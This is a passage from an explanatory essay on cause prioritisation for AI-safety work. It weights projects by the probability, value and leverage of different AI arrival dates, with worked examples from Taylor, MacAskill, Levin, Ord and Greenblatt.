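For direct work, planning for the early date is better only if the work reduces risk by enough more to make up for a less valuable future. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that it would need to reduce risk by about 30 to 50% more. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. In the diminishing-returns model worked through earlier, early effort has about 1.6 times the effect when the field grows by 10% a year, so at that rate planning for the early date is only narrowly better for direct workers.

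The two authors wrote in January 2026, nearly two years before the end of 2027. A project that begins at the end of 2026 has only a year to affect that case, so fewer people can achieve much in it.

### The estimate, row by row

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future if there is no takeover and automated AI R&D arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, which requires avoiding several failures over the next century. Each percentage in the table is the estimated chance of avoiding one failure, given that humanity has avoided those in the rows above. Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

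| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never gain control of nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and different groups reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
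| **All four multiplied** | **0.210 / 0.0436** | **0.275 / 0.0681** | **0.157 / 0.0420** |
| Total the authors printed | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

**Concentrated power.** Taylor explains her figures in terms of who might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. She puts China's chance at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and the United States' at 85%, 55% and 35%. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains the advantage, and at 22%, 10% and 7% if the United States does. This last chance falls over time because slower progress and more preparation make a coup harder. The total risk for 2027 is 0.10 × 50% + 0.85 × 22% = 24%, mostly from the United States. For 2045 it is 0.50 × 50% + 0.35 × 7% = 27%, almost all from China.

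Much therefore depends on whether China catches up. Taylor and MacAskill argue that China would have more time to make advanced chips, and might expand factories faster if later AI progress depends mainly on chip production. If Taylor had used both countries' 2035 chances for 2045 as well, this row would have risen to 81% and her total to about 0.17, still below her figure for 2027.

**Other catastrophes.** The risk rises slowly the later advanced AI arrives, because the world spends more years with dangerous AI abilities and no reliable defence. This row barely affects the result.

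MacAskill and Taylor both give 2035 the highest figure for good enough values. They fear that an early arrival would let a small group hurriedly lock in its values, and MacAskill thinks Chinese leadership would make good outcomes much less likely. His figures are far lower than Taylor's because he gives some weight to the view that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, have good enough values.

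**Reflection and compromise** could go wrong if people fixed their values too early, suppressed true ideas, fell for highly persuasive ideologies made by AI, or failed to strike bargains that serve several sets of values. Taylor gives 2045 a much lower figure than 2035. MacAskill gives the two dates almost the same figure, because strict state control over information might protect people from harmful ideas. He is particularly unsure about this row.

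The two authors also assume that anyone who passes all four tests reaches a near-best future at the same rate at every date, so they set that final term to 1.

Taylor's rows for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the printed 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, not the printed 0.043. With the corrected totals, a 2035 arrival is worth 75% more than a 2045 arrival on Taylor's figures and 62% more on MacAskill's, instead of the printed 93% and 58%. Someone would need to reduce takeover risk by 62–75% more in the 2045 case than in the 2035 case to prefer working on the 2045 case. 2035 still ranks first on both authors' figures, followed by 2027 and then 2045.

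Unrounded figures also slightly raise the advantage of 2035 over 2027, to 31% for Taylor and 56% for MacAskill. Taylor and MacAskill name concentrated power as the main reason that early arrival scores worse. But the row on concentrated power accounts for only a 5% difference between 2027 and 2035 on Taylor's figures and 8% on MacAskill's, while the rows on values and reflection account for 10–22% each. This may be partly because both also worry about power shared by perhaps a hundred people, which lowers their figures in the row on values.

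Taylor and MacAskill also rank 2045 last for different reasons. Most of Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 comes from the row on reflection, and most of MacAskill's comes from the row on values. Their agreement on the ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Small changes to the estimates can change how the arrival dates rank. Raising MacAskill's 2045 figure for good values from 13.7% to 14.5% would reverse the order of his 2027 and 2045 totals. Taylor's 2027 total would exceed her 2035 total if she lowered her 2035 figures for values and reflection by ten and six points. She and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made early arrival look best. They first expected later arrival to lead to better futures, because early arrival seemed chaotic, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They consider the reminder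 to count the value of the future more important than their numbers.

### Facts, values and personal position

Several of these disputes are about facts. Greenblatt's 50% and Ord's 20% for the next five years refer to different milestones, but the milestones are probably not different enough to explain the gap. Taylor and MacAskill leave probability out of their comparison, so a reader has to add it before choosing a date. Adding it changes little for the safety team, because the team gives 30% to arrival by the end of 2029 and 29% to arrival in 2030–2036.

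The dispute over arrival dates will resolve as time passes. Whether early arrival is survivable by default and how often slow projects succeed on a large scale are also factual questions, but the evidence may come too late to help anyone plan. A new movement, for example, can take a decade to show results.

The choice between preventing a takeover and improving the future afterwards depends partly on values. Greenblatt says the objection he finds most persuasive is that a large share of the work should aim at better futures, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain. MacAskill's figures for 2027 imply that a future without a takeover could still be about 23 times better than expected, while Taylor's imply it could be less than five times better. Much of that difference comes from the moral question of which values are good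 enough, which more forecasting can't answer.

Most of the table is irrelevant to a planner who cares only whether people now alive survive. She would set aside the higher value that Taylor and MacAskill give to a 2035 future and plan for whichever arrival date lets her reduce the risk of death most, after allowing for how likely each date is.

Other apparent disagreements come from people's circumstances. Delaney thinks that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and that high-school students should focus on later dates, even if they all have the same forecast. Greenblatt limits his advice to most of the *quality-weighted* supply of labour, so it already leans towards experienced people. One of Ord's readers on LessWrong, writing as someone young with few resources, said that only a desperate step, such as throwing away a career,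 could make a difference if AI comes soon. Long-term preparation gave that reader something useful to do.

Ord accepts such specialisation. He told Wiblin that individuals don't need to hedge against every arrival date, provided that governments and the safety community make sure someone is working on each plausible one. A researcher at an AI company can prepare for advanced AI arriving in 2028 while a student trains for its arrival in 2040.

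## Combining the weights into a plan

The safety team has now estimated how likely automated AI R&D is to arrive in each period, how much the outcome would matter, and how far present work could change it. It can combine these estimates to choose between projects in six steps:

1. Split the future into periods, with boundaries where plans would change. Levin uses four-year periods because policy careers tend to follow American presidential terms.
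2. Give each period a probability or a share of decision importance.
3. Multiply by the value of an outcome in that period.
4. For each project, multiply by its leverage in that period. A project has no leverage over an arrival that comes before it is finished.
5. Add up each project's products and compare the totals.
6. Divide each product by its project's total to get that project's planning weights.

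Suppose the team is choosing between a year of safety research and a year of recruiting. It takes the research leverage from the model in which total effort grows by 10% a year. For recruiting, it guesses that the year would add 0.3 researcher-years by 2028, two by 2033, five by 2041 and ten by 2051. It multiplies each by what a researcher-year is worth at that date, interpolating Taylor and MacAskill's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 to the middle of each period. They gave no estimate for later dates, so the team reuses the 2045 figure.

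| Arrival | Probability | Value | Probability × value | Research leverage | Research score | Recruiting leverage | Recruiting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 30% | 1.0 | 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 2030–2036 | 29% | 1.3 | 38 | 0.62 | 23 | 1.24 | 47 |
| 2037–2046 | 14% | 1.1 | 15 | 0.28 | 4 | 1.40 | 22 |
| 2047–2056 | 6% | 0.8 | 5 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.10 | 5 |
| Total | | | 88 | | 58 | | 83 |

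Recruiting wins by 83 to 58, but it would lose if it brought in 30% fewer researchers than the team guessed. The table leaves out the 20% chance that AI R&D is automated after 2056 or never, on the assumption that neither project would make much difference then.

The planning weights are 52%, 40%, 7% and 1% for research, and 11%, 57%, 26% and 6% for recruiting. The team therefore has a different set of weights for each project, even though it has only one forecast. It can use the weights to decide which arrival dates to design each project for, but not to decide which project is better, because dividing by the totals removes the difference between the two totals, 83 and 58. If leverage in each period were the same for every option, the team could use one set of weights for all of them.

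In step 2, weighting by probability suits work that has to be finished before AI arrives, and weighting by decision importance suits work that can still matter afterwards. A planner who uses decision importance should skip step 3, because that weight already includes how much the decisions matter.

A reader of Delaney's post proposed an easier version, a grid with kinds of work as rows, periods as columns, and a rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. The table fills in such a grid with invented ratings based on Delaney's examples. It weights the periods 34, 43, 18 and 5, which are the team's "probability × value" figures scaled to add up to 100.

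| Kind of work | By 2029 | 2030–2036 | 2037–2046 | 2047–2056 | Total if high = 3, medium = 2, low = 1 | Total if high = 10, medium = 3, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inside AI companies | High | Low | None | None | 145 | 383 |
| US government policy | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 200 | 300 |
| Growing the safety community | None | Medium | High | High | 155 | 359 |

The reader hoped a grid would reveal work that is useful whenever AI arrives. Government policy ranks first on the first scale for that reason, but last on the second. Words like "high" and "medium" don't show how large the differences are, so a planner who uses a grid should at least decide whether high leverage means two or ten times as much as medium.

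### Projects that take years to pay off

Toby Ord's book example is the simplest case of step 4. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have its effect keeps 80% of its expected value. In his essay for Forethought, he recalls hesitating to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

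A project that keeps 80% of its value has to be 1.25 times as good as a quick one to match it (1 ÷ 0.8), and better still if quick work does more good when AI arrives early. Suppose quick work does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. On Ord's forecast, the quick project then scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the slower project has to be 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 times as good.

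| Forecast | Chance of arrival within five years | How much better a five-year project must be | The same, if quick work does three times as much good early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, transformative AI | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| Safety team, automated AI R&D | 42% | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Greenblatt, automated AI R&D | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |

If, as Ord believes, a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, many five-year projects would pass his test, but far fewer would pass Greenblatt's. The table assumes that a book is worthless if AI arrives before the book has had its effect, which is too harsh for a book about governing a world that already has advanced AI.

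### Levin's master's degree

The choice is harder when a person could do useful work throughout but would do it better after a delay. In *Timelines to what*, Levin considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. She achieves nothing while she studies, but the degree makes her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, when the rest of her CV starts to matter more.

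If she plans only by a median arrival date at the end of 2033, the options tie. The job gives her seven years of work before AI arrives. The degree gives her five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years in the job.

Levin then replaces the median with a distribution and reports that the degree "barely wins". He states his inputs and verdicts in words, so the sums from here on are a reconstruction and may differ in detail from his. Suppose the chance that AI hasn't yet arrived averages 95% in 2027–28, 74% in 2029–32 and 47% in 2033–36, which fits his median. The job gives her 2 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.74 + 4 × 0.47 = 6.74 expected years of work before arrival. The degree gives her 1.4 × (4 × 0.74 + 4 × 0.47) = 6.78. The degree does better than it did with the median because the total now includes work after 2033.

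Levin next uses Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance instead of arrival dates. He weights her work in each period by the share of important decisions that people make then. He applies the leverage multipliers last.

| Period | Decision importance | Job now | Degree | Leverage | Job now, with leverage | Degree, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
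| 2029–2032 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total to 2036 | 60 | 60 | 63 | | 90 | 63 |

Without leverage, the degree scores 63 and the job 60. Including leverage raises the job's score to 90 and leaves the degree's at 63. Adding the years after 2036 brings the total weight to 103. Rescaling the weights to sum to 100% gives the 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of Levin's DIAL distribution, and changes the scores to 61 for the degree and 87 for the job. Her work after 2036 is the same either way, so Levin's multiplier of one third for those years doesn't affect her choice.

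The multiplier of three for the years before 2029 decides the matter. The degree adds 18 points after 2028 (40% of 45) and costs 15 points, times the multiplier, before then. It therefore stops winning once the multiplier passes 1.2. Put the other way round, the degree has to raise her yearly effect by a third of the multiplier:

- 33% if the multiplier is 1
- 67% if it is 2
- 100% if it is 3

Levin took his multipliers from an internal survey that his employer, Coefficient Giving, ran in 2024. He calls this "crudely repurposing" the median answers, because the survey asked a slightly different question. He keeps them because the arguments for larger ratios seem to him about as good as those for smaller ones.

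Changing his other assumptions strengthens the case for the degree less than one might expect. If its 40% boost lasted for her whole career, the break-even multiplier would rise only from 1.2 to about 1.6, because the years after 2036 count for so little. If some of the decisions due before 2029 are made before she could start work in January 2027, she gives up less by studying. But with a multiplier of three, the two options would tie only if six of the 15 points remained. A part-time degree is more promising. If she could do 60% of her normal work while studying, it would break even at a multiplier of three.

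A master's degree is also a mild case because, as Levin points out, it is a fairly flexible investment, useful in many possible versions of the 2030s. Research written specifically for a late arrival of advanced AI does worse, because researchers must guess what AI development will look like by then. Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, though he says he probably won't return to his own after a four-year leave of absence.

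### One person's plan and the whole field's

A plan already contains a hedge if its weights for early arrival are higher than the probabilities. The safety team puts a 30% probability on arrival by the end of 2029 but gives those years 52% of its research weight. If it then shifts more research towards 2028 "as a hedge", it counts neglectedness twice. It might still shift more if it cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average outcome, but it should give that as the reason.

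A whole field has to hedge more deliberately, because its own choices change the leverage of further work. Suppose 200 researchers are split evenly between preparing for early and late arrival. They all agree that probability and value together favour early arrival by 60 to 40, and that the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on the same case. One more person is then worth 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 on early arrival and 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 on late. If each researcher separately chooses early arrival for this reason, nobody is left to prepare for late arrival, and it becomes the more valuable case to work on. The best split is 120 to 80, where one more person is worth 0.5 on either.

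Each person therefore needs to consider what others are doing as well as her own beliefs about AI. Ord thinks that funders, career advisers and movement builders should look after the field's portfolio, since few others can see enough of it. Levin isn't sure the AI safety field is far from the split his own weights imply.

Individuals in a well-balanced field can still specialise completely. Suppose a government adviser can add 4 points to the early case or 3 to the late case, and a student can add 0.5 to the early case or 2 to the late case. If both divide their time equally, they add 2.25 points to the early case and 2.5 to the late case. If the adviser works only on the early case and the student only on the late case, they add 4 and 2. Specialising therefore adds 1.75 more points to the early case and 0.5 fewer to the late case, so it is better unless the late case matters at least 3.5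 times as much.

### Keeping options open

Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Ord thinks government ministers may treat a broad AI timeline the same way, by picking whichever date in the range suits them. The mayor's town needs an evacuation plan it could use next month, and it also needs to start on earthworks that would take years to finish.

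Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is also risky, because Ord expects it to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. So it matters which projects leave room to change course. Delaney argues that people can move from early preparation to late more easily than the reverse, which gives early projects a small advantage that the team can estimate.

Suppose an organization is choosing between a testing tool and a training school. The tool is worth 3 if AI R&D is automated by the end of 2029 and 1 if it is automated later. The school is worth 0 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

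- Tool: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.60
- School: 0.7 × 2.2 = 1.54

The tool leads narrowly. By the middle of 2027 the team will know whether METR's doubling time has slowed to more than six months, which has a 38% chance according to the team's three models combined. If it has, the team's estimate of the chance of early arrival would fall to about 26%, and the school would lead by 1.63 to 1.52. If it hasn't, the estimate would rise to about 33% and the tool would stay ahead.

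Starting with the tool and keeping the right to switch is therefore worth 0.38 × 0.11 = 0.04 more than committing to the tool, a gain of under 3%. The team should sign a short lease if that costs almost nothing extra, but it shouldn't pay much to keep the choice open or leave both projects half-staffed while it waits for METR's figures. If the school were worth 4 in the late case, it would be the better choice whether or not the trend slowed, and waiting for the figures would have no value.

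Regret can also lead people to the wrong project. Under a formal decision rule called minimax regret, people choose the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Suppose the school is worth 10 points if arrival is late and 0 if it is early, while the tool is worth 1 if arrival is late and 3 if it is early. The team could miss out on at most 3 points by building the school and 9 by building the tool, so under this rule it would build the school. Because the rule ignores probability, the choice would be the same even if early arrival were 90% likely, when the tool has an expected value of 2.8 and the school only 1. The school has the higher expected value only if the chance of early arrival is below 75%.

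The fear of having wasted years on a school, which Ord warns about, makes people favour the tool instead. Someone who built a modest tool in 2027 never sees the graduates a school could have produced by 2040, so choosing the tool doesn't feel like a mistake, though it is the larger one. A team can guard against this by writing down the expected value of each option when it chooses and later judging itself by those estimates.

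### Revising the weights

A piece of news should change only the weights that it bears on.

| Observation | Weight to change |
|---|---|
| METR's doubling time speeds up or slows down on long tasks | Probability |
| 2029 ends without automated AI R&D | Probability |
| Companies or governments agree to a long pause | Probability moves later; leverage may change too, if the pause brings in new researchers |
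| Governments start to fund safety research on a large scale | Leverage on later periods falls |
| A member of the team takes a senior government post | That person's leverage |
| China starts making advanced chips in large numbers | Value of later periods falls, if Taylor and MacAskill are right about authoritarian influence |
| The planner changes her mind about whether future people count equally | Value |

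The easiest case is when the event has not happened by the end of 2029. The team then drops the first period and divides each remaining probability by their total. The new probabilities are about 42% for 2030–2036, 20% for 2037–2046, 9% for 2047–2056 and 29% for later or never.

News about leverage can change a plan just as much without changing the forecast. If the team learned that total effort on safety was growing by 25% a year instead of 10%, the share of its research weight on arrival by the end of 2029 would rise from 52% to 69%, because it would be less worried about a shortage of researchers in the 2030s. A colleague who saw only the new plan might mistakenly think the team had become more worried about 2028.

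Some evidence changes two weights in opposite directions. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes early arrival more likely, but the earlier AI comes, the less time there is to prepare. Suppose the team raises its probability of arrival by the end of 2029 from 30% to 45%, including a rise from 8% to 20% for arrival before the middle of 2028. An 18-month project starting in January 2027 can affect only arrivals between those two dates, whose probability rises from 22% to 25%. The new forecast therefore barely strengthens the case for that project, but it strengthens the case for a three-month project far more.

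Multipliers also need to stay attached to calendar dates. If the student took the job and 2029 begins without transformative AI, she might reconsider the degree. With two years of study, she would now lose half of the importance in 2029–2032, or 12.5 points. She would gain 40% of the other half and of the 20 points for 2033–2036, which is 13 points. On Levin's figures, which give every year from 2029 to 2036 the same leverage, the degree now comes out slightly ahead. If she instead moves the multiplier of three to whichever years are closest, the degree will lose every time she reconsiders it, and she will never invest in anything slow, however long AI takes to arrive.

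### Errors and how to spot them

A plan built around a forecast's mode or median does not prepare for advanced AI arriving earlier or later. Ord illustrates this with Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, in which the next presidential term was the most likely period, at 35%. A plan made only for that term would have been too late in 28% of cases and out of date in 37%.

A planner who mistakes a conditional forecast for an unconditional one usually ends up with probabilities that add up to 100% and leave nothing for "later or never". How much this matters depends on the condition. Ignoring the Forecasting Research Institute's "if AGI comes before 2100" multiplies every period's probability by 1.25. The planning weights for AI work don't change, but AI work looks 25% more valuable than it should compared with work that is useful whether or not AGI arrives. Ignoring the AI Futures Project's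 assumption that nobody slows AI down is worse, because a slowdown would move probability from early periods to late ones. The planner then gives too much weight to the next few years.

Catastrophe risk is probably double-counted if the same war or pandemic would appear in the reasons for two columns. The safety team has done this slightly, because its 15% for "never" covers some of the catastrophes before superintelligence that Taylor and MacAskill's figures in the Forethought note already allow for. In those figures, such catastrophes cut the value of a 2045 arrival by 2 or 3% compared with 2027. An overlap of that size doesn't matter here, unlike the yearly discount for catastrophe that the team has already ruled out.

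An organisation that reports planning weights as forecasts will refuse to bet at the odds it quotes, and those odds may change with the speaker's job. For arrival by the end of 2029, the safety team's researchers would say 52% and its recruiters 11%, though both forecast 30%. Anyone who hears a surprising probability from an AI organisation can ask whether other departments, such as fundraising, would give the same one.

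The last error is to let one multiplier settle the question without saying so. Anyone can detect this by changing each input in turn to see where the decision flips. In the master's case, it flips at an early multiplier of 1.2, and estimates of that multiplier vary widely. The direct model of effort gave between 2.2 and 4.8, and the growth model gives 1. A policy assistant who would spend 2027 drafting rules for AI companies fits the direct model and should probably take the job. One who would spend it organising events to bring newcomers into the field fits the growth model, and on Levin's own figures she should take the degree.
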